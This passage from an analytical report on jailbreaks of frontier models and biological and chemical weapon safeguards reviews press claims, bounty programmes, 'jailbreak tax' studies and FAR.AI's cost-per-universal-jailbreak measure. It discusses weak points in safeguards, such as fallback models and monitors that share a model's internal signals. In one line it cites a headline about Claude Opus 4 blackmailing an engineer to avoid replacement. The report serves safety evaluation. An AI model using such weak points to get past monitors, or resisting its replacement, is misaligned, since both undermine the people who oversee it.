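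How dangerous this is depends partly on what the smaller model knows. OpenAI reported scores of 40.3% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 46.2% for gpt-5-thinking on a hard set of health questions. On short factual questions without web search, the smaller model answered 22% correctly, compared with 55% for the larger one. It therefore seems to remember far less but to use medical knowledge nearly as well. A web search could fill some of the gaps, though neither test measures skill at making weapons.

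The significance of NBC News's results also depends on which small model the reporters tested, because OpenAI had described biological monitoring for the smaller reasoning model but not for the smaller fast one. If they used the API, they probably tested the reasoning model, because it was the only "mini" OpenAI listed there. In that case, the monitor should have caught any biological instructions the model gave them. If it failed to, that would be direct evidence against OpenAI's claim, and stronger than anything the three security companies found.

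If the reporters instead reached the smaller fast model through ChatGPT, the weakness would have been that OpenAI was moving people from a model with biological monitoring to one without it. OpenAI had published no biological test results showing that the smaller model did not need monitoring.

NBC News's figures also fit a third possibility, that the monitor blocked every biological answer from gpt-5-mini but let through the ones about explosives and nuclear weapons. NBC News described an answer that gave steps for making a pathogen, but did not identify the model that wrote it. Without a breakdown by model and subject, the 49% figure is a good reason to investigate the fallback but is not enough to conclude that the biological safeguards failed.

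The result is also a reason for caution about relying on refusal scores. OpenAI had reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini responded safely to 93.6% of difficult biological prompts. If NBC News tested this model, a single jailbreak made it comply about half the time, though the two tests used different mixes of questions.

OpenAI again did not dispute the findings, which NBC News had sent to the company after its August call for vulnerability reports. A spokesperson replied that asking for help with mass harm violates OpenAI's usage policies, that the company may ban people who do so repeatedly, and that it constantly refines its models and holds events to find weaknesses. The reply, as NBC News reported it, included no date for a fix.

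NBC News kept its prompt secret because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem in several of the models. OpenAI's safety argument relied on fixing public jailbreaks quickly. NBC's jailbreak was never public, but OpenAI had received it directly, which should have made it easier to fix. It isn't clear whether gpt-5-mini was among the models still affected.

### Grok 4, two days after release

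NeuralTrust had made a similar claim in July about Grok 4, the model that Elon Musk's company xAI released on 9 July 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack* reported success rates of 67% for Molotov cocktail instructions, 50% for questions about methamphetamine and 30% for questions about toxins. The toxin result came closest to biology, but xAI had not yet published a claim that it could contradict. A week after the release, Nolan (2025) found in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had published no safety report, although its adviser Dan Hendrycks said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published on 20 August, described biology skills well above those of human experts, filters against help with biological and chemical weapons, and a "low risk" of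 malicious use overall. It also reported that Grok 4 answered no more than 1% of harmful requests when testers added a jailbreak. But Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its own customers, found that the model scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks than others it had evaluated. xAI did not say when it had turned on the filters, so NeuralTrust may have attacked Grok 4 before they were in place.

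## Were the jailbroken answers good enough to help anyone?

Outsiders know little about the quality of the answers in the publicised jailbreaks. The best evidence from 2025 comes from Anthropic, which found that jailbroken answers usually lacked detail and that novices who used one particular jailbreak did no better than novices with web search. Researchers have since found jailbreaks that barely reduce a capable model's accuracy, so developers can't count on poor answers as a safeguard.

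### What can be wrong with an answer that looks dangerous

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) classifies responses to jailbreaks as refusals or as irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect or successful answers. Only a successful answer would help an attacker. According to the paper, the usual scoring methods overestimate the number of successful answers, partly because elaborate attacks often make the reply stray from what the user wanted.

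Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, give a harmless example. They reworded an arithmetic problem about a worker's pay so that a model would refuse to solve it, then jailbroke the model. It gave a detailed explanation and an answer of 7 kilograms, but the correct answer was 20.

Anyone can check that sum, but to spot a similar mistake in a laboratory procedure, a novice would need the knowledge they were asking the model for. They might discover the mistake only when the experiment failed, and still not know which step caused it. Someone who tries many versions of a prompt may also get conflicting answers and have no way to choose between them. A trained biologist would catch more of these errors, so a flawed answer may be more useful to an expert than to the novices that both companies worried about most.

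An accurate answer may also add little to what is already public. Stef Batalis, the Georgetown researcher who reviewed answers for NBC News, pointed out that scientists publish detailed methods so that others can repeat their work, and that a Google search finds the same information. But a novice still has to find the right papers and understand them. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told NBC News that having an infinitely patient expert to answer every question is more useful than not having one.

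### Eight questions, marked for detail

In its public challenge on chemical weapons, Anthropic compared the jailbroken answers with those of a helpful-only model. For each of the eight questions, it listed details that the helpful-only model frequently gave, and gave an answer points for each one it included. The table shows the average scores. The jailbroken averages include only answers that reached the pass mark.

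| Question | Jailbroken answers | Pass mark | Helpful-only answers | Jailbroken score as a share of helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6.2 | 6 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5.0 | 5 | 7.2 | 69% |
| Total | 38.7 | 35 | 55.95 | 69% |

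Anthropic described the helpful-only scores as "consistently much higher", but the jailbroken answers scored higher on the second question, probably because their scores left out the failures. The helpful-only model averaged 4.4 on that question, so some of its answers may well have scored below the pass mark of 4, and Anthropic included those in the average.

The scores also understate what the jailbreaks could have produced, because participants moved on to the next question as soon as they passed. Across all eight questions, the jailbroken answers beat the pass marks by a total of only 3.7 points, 2 of which came from the sixth question. The average score on the eighth was exactly the pass mark.

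Anthropic acknowledged that early stopping probably explained much of the gap, but still concluded that many jailbreaks degrade a model's answers. The amount of work participants needed to pass gives that conclusion some support, because they would have passed sooner if the missing details had been easy to get.

Even a perfect comparison would not show how useful the answers were. Points are given for agreement with the helpful-only model, so an error that the model often repeats could earn a point. The scoring also counts every detail equally, although some omissions might ruin the whole procedure and others might not matter. An answer with 69% of the points could therefore be nearly as useful as the original or completely useless.

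### Twenty-four novices and one jailbreak

Anthropic tested usefulness more directly in a small trial, described in an appendix to its safeguards report. It recruited 24 people with backgrounds in science or engineering but no experience in biology, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. The work was entirely on paper. People with extensive biosecurity experience marked the plans against a scheme Anthropic had prepared beforehand.

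Eight participants had only internet search, eight had a helpful-only model, and the last eight had a model with its safeguards on, plus a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert red-teamer.

The helpful-only group did significantly better than the jailbreak and internet search groups. The jailbreak group performed about as well as the internet search group, with no statistically significant difference. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak came with a large loss of capability, but warned readers not to assume the same of all jailbreaks.

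The gap between the helpful-only group and the jailbreak group is the stronger finding, because it was large enough to show up even in a small trial. It means the unprotected model gave real help with planning, and people who used the jailbreak missed much of that help.

The comparison with internet search is weaker. With eight people in each group, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large. OpenAI designed its quiz study of ChatGPT agent to detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Anthropic found no significant difference, but the jailbreak could have given a moderate advantage over web search that Anthropic would probably have missed.

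Technical problems also complicate the result. Participants in the jailbreak group had trouble getting into the model and the tool at first, so Anthropic gave them three days instead of two. The extra day makes their poor performance more striking, though the lost time and frustration may have hurt them more than it helped. Anthropic confirmed that they could get answers about virology from the model, and it helped anyone who reported errors. The trial still can't separate the effect of worse answers from the effect of an awkward tool, though a real attacker might have the same trouble with the tool.

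Anthropic did not say which model the participants used, so the result may not apply to Claude Opus 4. In a separate planning test, Opus 4 raised participants' success about 2.5-fold, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. NBC News reported that in what appears to be the same test, neither the group with Opus 4 nor the group with only the internet produced a plan that would clearly cause mass casualties. A jailbreak that preserved the model's full ability would therefore have improved a novice's plan, but not necessarily enough to cause mass casualties.

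*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a larger trial, had novices carry out laboratory procedures with or without help from language models. The researchers had planned for a large effect, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group would complete the core sequence. Measuring progress step by step revealed effects of the models that a count of successes and failures missed. Novices with a jailbroken model might similarly get further than those with web search and still fail to finish.

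### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can make a model less capable, a loss researchers call the "jailbreak tax". It is hard to measure on harmful questions, because few people are qualified to mark the answers and most outsiders have no unprotected model for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They then jailbroke the models and marked their answers.

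*The Jailbreak Tax* defines the tax as the fraction of a model's accuracy that is lost when it is jailbroken, or (B − J) / B. B is the share of questions the model gets right before it is made to refuse them, and J is the share it gets right among those it answers when jailbroken. One of Meta's Llama models normally got 93.9% of a set of school math problems right. The worst jailbreak imposed a tax of up to 91%, which implies that the model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell to as low as about 8%.

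Other jailbreaks barely worsened the same model's answers. How often a jailbreak got past the refusals also didn't predict how much it worsened the answers, so readers can infer very little about answer quality from a report that a jailbreak works 99% of the time.

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks did not reduce accuracy less in larger Llama models than in smaller ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reached a different conclusion with newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on harmless science questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7%. An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

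The two studies used different models and mostly different attacks, so they don't directly contradict each other. The difference in attacks may matter a great deal, because many in the 2026 study came from bug bounty hunters and government testers, who had developed them against working safeguards and had a reason to keep the answers useful. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each set of questions, as a determined attacker would, and reported the best result.

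The tests included the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 but not Claude Opus 4. One broad family of jailbreaks reduced Sonnet 4's accuracy by less than 10%, so it would be unsafe to assume that jailbreaking Opus 4 spoiled its answers.

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that need more reasoning. Averaged across the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the question set that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the set that needed the least. In preliminary tests of longer tasks that the model does on its own, some jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. This may partly explain why the jailbreak in Anthropic's 2025 trial did so badly, since writing a complete plan takes more reasoning than recalling a fact.

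Zhu and colleagues' study is limited because they assumed that performance losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones, and because most of their 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. But they found a few jailbreaks that left a model's abilities nearly intact, which is enough to show that this is possible.

This weakens a secondary part of Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had argued that degraded answers further reduced risk on days when a public jailbreak was available. It also relied on degradation against attackers who need only a short exchange with the model, because a brief gap in the defences could be enough for them and poor answers were one of the few remaining protections. A year later, Zhu and colleagues recommended that safety arguments for the most capable models not depend on jailbreaks making those models perform much worse.

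### Which published answers did an expert check?

For the publicised jailbreaks, there is almost no measurement of this kind. The table sets out who is known to have judged the answers.

| Case | Who judged the answers | What is known about their quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pliny: Claude Opus 4, chemical weapons | Not reported | Nothing |
| FAR.AI: Claude Opus 4, sarin | FAR.AI | Its chief executive called them "helpful" |
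| FAR.AI: Claude Opus 4, biology | FAR.AI; Anthropic, at least in part | Anthropic acknowledged harmful answers, but nobody published a score |
| NeuralTrust: GPT-5, petrol bomb | NeuralTrust | It withheld the details |
| Tenable: GPT-5, petrol bomb | Tenable | Readers can see screenshots |
| SPLX: GPT-5, bomb | SPLX, with its own tool | Press coverage quoted only the opening lines |
| NBC News: gpt-5-mini, several subjects | The reporters | No breakdown by subject |
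| NBC News: oss-120b, biological weapons | Stef Batalis | Many plausible steps, unlikely to work together |

Batalis appears to be the only named outside specialist who reviewed any of these answers. She found that individual steps often looked correct, though some were technically advanced, and that the model seemed to have taken them from different sources. A novice could easily miss that problem, because a web search might confirm every step even if the whole procedure would fail. She read only answers from oss-120b, so her findings don't apply to GPT-5 or Claude.

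Expert review is essential for answers about nerve agents and viruses, but it matters less for a petrol bomb, which is simple enough that most readers can recognise a working description. In the announcement that thezvi quoted, Gleave called FAR.AI's sarin answers "helpful" without mentioning a review by a chemist.

OpenAI employees reviewed some of the answers that ordinary users had received. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that some users got step-by-step guides that employees thought even high-school biology students could follow. This assessment is more worrying than Batalis's, and the employees had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But instructions that are easy to follow can still be wrong, and The Decoder did not report whether the employees had checked that these would work.

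### The argument over sarin

FAR.AI's result set off a dispute about whether the answers would have helped anyone. *We Need a Baseline for LLM-Aided Experiments*, a forum post from soon after the release, pointed out that Wikipedia already had comparable information. Its main complaint was that nobody could tell whether the answers would make an amateur's task easier, because nobody had measured how much instruction an amateur needs.

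The post proposed giving untrained people a budget, a language model and a harmless task, such as making ibuprofen or growing glowing bacteria, and comparing their conversations to the jailbroken text. A commenter replied that Anthropic had already run this kind of test with an unfiltered model for biology, but not for chemistry. The commenter overstated what Anthropic had done if they meant the test NBC News described, in which people only wrote plans. The 2026 laboratory trial came closer to the proposal, but it was also about biology, so the question about sarin is still unanswered.

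Participants in a later online discussion doubted that the published text was plausible. One thought that parts of it looked silly, including the time it allowed for one stage, and that an amateur could not simply order the materials. Another asked whether following it would lead to anything but failure or a visit from the police. These readers' impressions don't settle the matter. A bad time estimate might delay an attacker by a week, while an error in the procedure could make it useless.

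### Is accurate text enough?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued that alarming text is much less dangerous than it looks. According to Futurism's *Bug Tester*, Alex Sanderford, who leads trust and safety policy at Anthropic, told The New York Times that there is "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act. OpenAI said that the kind of expert stress-testing the newspaper described does not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm.

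Some of that difference is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the laboratory and find hard to write down. Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case is a good reason not to assume that written instructions are useless to a determined amateur, although growing a virus may demand different skills.

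Chatbots can produce accurate text about making biological weapons. In 2023 the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help assembling a deadly pathogen and got correct instructions, according to MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. He put the unassembled components in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a meeting at the White House. But Esvelt already knew enough to recognise a correct answer.

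*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on biology problems that they could solve at a computer (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Even so, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. If ordinary use already helps novices this much, the quality of jailbroken answers matters mainly for the narrower set of questions that the safeguards do block.

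## What did the developers change, and have later safeguards held?

Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their safeguards after the jailbreaks of 2025. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four developers' models and found no universal jailbreak of either company's leading model. Two other groups reported jailbreaking Claude models in 2026. One announced its result in a press release that omits the details needed to judge it, and the other tested many kinds of harmful requests but had no category for biological weapons.

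### What the bounties pay for

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it was offering between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. An earlier Anthropic programme had paid at most $15,000. By March 2026 the maximum was $35,000, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026).

OpenAI first ran a separate contest for each model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) followed the contest for ChatGPT agent. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

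| Programme | Top reward | What wins it | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $26,000 | A universal jailbreak, with more money for wider and better answers | CBRN in the safeguards report, biology on the bounty page |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | $35,000 | A new universal jailbreak, with more money for detail and accuracy | Biology, number not stated |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | $25,000 | The first single prompt that answers every question | Ten on biology and chemistry |
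| OpenAI, GPT-5, September 2025 | $25,000 | The same, without triggering moderation | Ten on biology and chemistry |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | $25,000, later $50,000 | The same, without triggering moderation | Five on biology |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 onwards, July 2026 | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set challenge | Biology, number not stated |

OpenAI sets a stricter requirement in its contests for individual models, where an attack that failed on a single question would miss the main prize. The first two contests also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts, and OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial success.

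Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak and decides how much by grading the answers the jailbreak gets from the model. People therefore have a reason to report an imperfect attack, and to keep looking after somebody else has collected a reward. Anthropic also gives participants free access to a copy of its latest model and classifiers, so they don't have to pay for thousands of failed attempts.

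For its GPT-5 biological bounty, OpenAI added the condition that an attack must not trigger moderation. The bounty therefore tested the whole system, unlike the petrol-bomb jailbreaks of August 2025. But testing began on 16 September, 40 days after the release. OpenAI had said in its safety document that it would learn of new jailbreaks quickly, but during those 40 days it had no biological bounty for GPT-5 to help it do so.

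The public can learn little from these programmes because of their secrecy terms. Accepted applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's 2025 and April 2026 agreements cover prompts, answers and findings. Anthropic lets participants reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need its permission to reveal the questions or any jailbreak, including one that Anthropic has already fixed.

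Anthropic could publish the number of successful attacks without describing any of them, which would help outsiders check its forecast of how often public jailbreaks would be available. It makes sense to keep a working attack secret, and even one that no longer works might help someone design another.

Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons in February 2025 shows that a company can safely release figures on participation and prizes. HackerOne, which ran the challenge, reported in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that participants logged more than 300,000 chats and that four teams shared $55,000. When OpenAI announced its later contests, it did not report any winners of the earlier ones.

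OpenAI also gave no reason for doubling the reward. Jailbreaks may have become harder to find, or the old reward may have attracted too few skilled people.

### Newer classifiers and wider margins

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had been improving its ASL-3 safeguards since it turned them on, and that its classifiers had become more sophisticated and accurate. It gave no detection rates in that announcement.

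The newer safeguards block more harmless questions. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told The Cognitive Revolution that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments, the system treated this as a biology question and moved him to an Opus model. Gleave said developers increasingly rely on very wide safety margins like this one.

A wide margin probably makes it harder to assemble dangerous help from innocent-looking questions, a route that Anthropic had dismissed in 2025 with little evidence. It also blocks some harmless questions from brewers and biologists. Gleave thinks a wide margin works for biology but can't work for cyber attacks, because malicious code closely resembles ordinary code and AI developers earn much of their revenue from programmers.

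Moving users to another model also requires adequate protection on that model. ChatGPT's fallback to gpt-5-mini created a similar weakness in 2025.

OpenAI kept its two-stage design and, for GPT-5.6, added "activation classifiers", which check the model's internal activity instead of its words for signs of misuse. However, OpenAI described them as a measure against cyber abuse. Gleave warned that such classifiers can make a system's layers less independent. If the model and its monitor rely on the same internal signals, an attack that distorts those signals might defeat both.

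Gleave thinks bans have improved less. Anthropic bars people in China from creating accounts, but he said that everyone he knows there has one, because resellers make it cheap to replace a banned account. He suggested requiring a minimum deposit, which would make new accounts more expensive without making users prove their identity. OpenAI's argument in 2025 relied partly on banning people who searched for jailbreaks, so cheap replacement accounts would weaken it.

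### Did the protections spread from biology to chemistry?

The bounties show no sign of broadening in scope. In March 2026 Anthropic was still asking only for jailbreaks that answered biological questions. OpenAI narrowed its bounty from ten questions on biology and chemistry in 2025 to five on biology alone in 2026.

FAR.AI's 2026 comparison provides better evidence of wider protection. It included chemical weapons and found no universal attack against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. A year earlier, one FAR.AI researcher had needed about six hours to get sarin instructions from Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's leading model is now protected against many chemical requests, but it is unclear from this result whether a classifier or better refusal training is responsible.

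### How the companies now word their claims

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having High capability in biology and chemistry, and in cybersecurity. It claims that the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks", which is almost exactly what OpenAI had written about ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI now argues for the claim somewhat differently. It emphasises that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain, so an attacker who completes one step should still fail later. By this argument, a jailbreak that gets a few dangerous answers is even weaker evidence against the claim than it was in 2025.

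OpenAI also reported spending more than 700,000 hours of computing time, equivalent to about 80 years on a single Nvidia A100 chip, on an automatic search for universal jailbreaks. That is far more than the few hundred hours specialists spent testing GPT-5's biological safeguards, although chip hours and expert hours are hard to compare.

The published evidence about biology had become less detailed by the spring of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that experts could get past the model's own refusals on biology with persistence. A classifier recognised the most serious of these jailbreaks, and the final safeguards blocked every severe one that OpenAI had verified. But the section on these tests does not give the number of testers, their hours or the number of attacks, all of which OpenAI had published for GPT-5's main biological testing campaign.

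Anthropic changed how it describes the attackers it wants to stop. Its 2025 policy required protection against "persistent attempts to misuse" a model. In February 2026, Anthropic described the ASL-3 standard as dealing mainly with people who have "relatively modest resources and expertise". A jailbreak that takes a specialist a week conflicts less with the newer wording.

At the same time, Anthropic wrote that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge it can run, so it can no longer make a strong case that their risk is low without safeguards. But it didn't think the tests proved that the risk was high. A laboratory trial it supported had given ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

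Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with an outside review in some circumstances. It considers the 2025 safeguards report an early version of this format. Unlike a single report at release, regular reports could show whether the company's forecasts hold.

### Whose discoveries led to the changes?

The developers attribute only some of these changes to outside jailbreaks. Anthropic repaired the biological bypass that FAR.AI reported in 2025, and OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after UK AISI broke them. In both cases, the outside group reported a specific weakness privately.

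OpenAI attributes part of the improvement in GPT-5.6 to its automated search, which found universal jailbreaks that the company then trained its safeguards to catch. One of Anthropic's public goals for 2026 is to develop a red-teaming method, probably heavily automated, that finds more than the hundreds of people in its bounty program combined. Anthropic says it will grade itself on this goal, but that it is not a firm commitment.

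Other changes followed public jailbreaks but had no stated connection to them. OpenAI opened applications for the GPT-5 bounty on 25 August 2025, less than three weeks after NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX announced their results. But it had launched nearly the same contest for ChatGPT agent in July, so it would probably have opened the GPT-5 bounty even without those jailbreaks.

Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI also replaced its test based on StrongReject with a harder one, in which a simulated attacker adapts over several messages. SPLX's technology chief had criticised OpenAI's tests as narrow in August 2025, when OpenAI was still citing StrongReject in its defence. OpenAI did not mention him or SPLX when it explained the change. It may have reached the same conclusion because its models were doing too well on the old test.

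The change Anthropic most clearly attributes to an outside jailbreak concerns cyber attacks. In June 2026 Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the model, and Anthropic complied by cutting off everyone. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow, non-universal jailbreak.

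Anthropic also disputed Pliny's examples, Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public. Anthropic added that its most important safeguards are separate from the model, so getting past the model's refusals doesn't turn them off. It also said it had reviewed recent use and found no evidence that anyone had got truly dangerous content.

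Anthropic's reply is much fuller than those it or OpenAI gave to most of the 2025 jailbreaks. It addresses the two most important questions, which model responded and whether the answer added anything, but outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic's account for both.

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic concluded from the incident that the industry had no consistent way to assess jailbreaks. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale with four measures: how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many areas it covers, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic also opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The scale could also be useful for biology because it measures breadth and severity separately, while the word "universal" tends to blur the two.

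### Thirty minutes with Claude Opus 4.6

After Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, AIM Intelligence, an AI safety company in Seoul, claimed to have jailbroken it in 30 minutes and obtained detailed instructions for making sarin and the smallpox virus. The announcement, which CIO Influence published as *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*, also mentions anthrax.

The sarin result resembles what FAR.AI got from Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The smallpox and anthrax results matter more because both agents are biological, so even the narrowest version of Anthropic's claim covers them. If AIM got good answers to most biological questions in half an hour, Anthropic could hardly maintain that universal jailbreaks had become significantly more difficult.

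The press release isn't enough to establish that. AIM called the weakness "near-universal" and wrote that it had worked on several sensitive topics, but this could mean it worked on only one question in each. The press release contains no count of biological questions, no comparison with an unprotected model, no opinion from an outside biologist and no reply from Anthropic.

The 30 minutes may also leave out preparation. A few weeks earlier, AIM had announced a jailbreak of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which it said took less than five minutes. AIM may have started with a nearly ready method, as NeuralTrust did with GPT-5.

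AIM described the instructions as actionable, a judgement that requires expertise in virology. But the answers were not necessarily poor, since Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost little accuracy under the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested.

AIM also sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. The claim is a reason to test Opus 4.6, but until biologists report that they have checked the answers, it is weak evidence about how well the model's biological safeguards work.

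### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI tried to make such claims comparable by attacking four models in the same way: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It collected known jailbreaks, added a few of its own, and combined them into about 1,500 attacks, some at random and some with an expert's guidance. In total, it sent several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

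FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini, and none for Claude or GPT.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58, or $24 for cyber attacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000, none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000, none found |

The cost is roughly what an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend on model access per universal jailbreak found. In a hypothetical case where someone spends $6,000 testing attacks and 100 of them turn out to be universal, the cost is $60 each. A safeguard that lets fewer attacks through makes each universal jailbreak more expensive to find.

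When no attack succeeds, the calculation can give only a minimum. If FAR.AI had picked 1,500 attacks at random and all had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as one in 500, at the usual 95% confidence level. So the result shows that universal jailbreaks of these two models are rare among attacks of this kind but, as FAR.AI pointed out, it doesn't show that none exist.

The measure has other limits:

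- **It depends on prices.** A developer that charges more for access will look harder to break, even if its safeguards are no better. Prices can't explain the main finding, though, since hundreds of attacks worked on two models and none on the others.
- **It leaves out skill and time.** FAR.AI based its headline figures on an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.
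- **It leaves out attacks that adapt.** FAR.AI did not let its attacks change in response to a refusal, although a real attacker would do this. It also held some attacks back.
- **It is not a market price.** It measures the difficulty of searching and not what a criminal would pay for the result.

FAR.AI therefore presents the test as a minimum standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that passing doesn't make a model secure, but failing means people can break it with attacks that other developers already know how to stop. Someone could find some ingredients of the successful attacks in about fifteen minutes of web searching.

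Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that Grok and Gemini were both notably robust on biology and much weaker on chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, so the costs for both models need careful interpretation when the subject is biology. FAR.AI did not find that anyone can get biological weapons help from Gemini for the headline figure of $300.

The two accounts of Grok are difficult to reconcile. FAR.AI wrote that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain it tested, but according to the summary of Gleave's interview, the most transferable attacks worked in up to four domains. Perhaps the $58 attack extracted some harmful information in every domain but passed the three-quarters mark in only some of them.

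Claude and GPT also had an advantage because FAR.AI had been reporting weaknesses to Anthropic and OpenAI since 2025, which gave both companies time to prepare for the kinds of attack it favours. Their result is therefore slightly weaker evidence of how they would do against an unfamiliar attacker, although outside testing is supposed to improve products in this way.

According to Gleave, layered systems now hold up better because a jailbroken model tends to discuss the harmful request openly in its written reasoning, where a monitor can catch it. FAR.AI can usually jailbreak the model itself. Results for GPT-5.6 Sol fit this explanation. The model refused only 59% of requests in one set of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, but FAR.AI found no universal cyber jailbreak of the complete system. This comparison is rough because the two groups used different prompts.

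Gleave has researched the subject for ten years and spent most of that time believing that defenders could not win. He now thinks they have the advantage in stopping models from giving long, detailed help with harmful requests. That advantage doesn't extend to open-weight models, which FAR.AI left out of the comparison and has never needed more than a few hours to break.

### Can a model hold and still be "reliably breakable"?

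A study of some of the same models reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that even the best models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated attack. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The study covers 7,826 harmful requests.

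Most of the disagreement comes from what each group counted.

| | FAR.AI | Franco |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Six kinds of weapon or attack, including biological | Ten categories of harm, with none specifically for biological or chemical weapons |
| A success | One attack that works on more than three quarters of a domain's requests | One harmful answer to one request |
| Attacks that adapt to refusals | Left out | Included |
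| What the test covers | The safeguards that developers ship | Mainly the model, without accounting for filters and monitoring around the product |
| Result for Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak | Harmful answers in 2.72% of attempts in the main comparison |

If a model answered five of 100 forbidden questions, each in response to a different attack, Franco would correctly record a success rate of 5% and FAR.AI would correctly record no universal jailbreak. Someone who wanted any harmful text, such as an insult or propaganda, would have good reason to consider the model breakable, but it would be much less useful to someone who needed dozens of particular answers about a virus.

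The results also depend on the subject tested. Franco's categories include hate speech, copyright infringement and medical advice. Fable 5 did worst on misinformation, where 21.7% of attempts succeeded. Biological questions may have been included under a category such as "dangerous instructions" or "national-security threat", but the published results don't report them separately.

The two studies agree on cyber attacks, the only subject that both groups clearly covered. Franco got only four confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5 in about 1,450 attempts, or 0.28%. Opus 4.8, which FAR.AI did not include, gave such answers in 9.24% of attempts. The apparent conflict over Fable 5 therefore comes largely from subjects that FAR.AI never tested.

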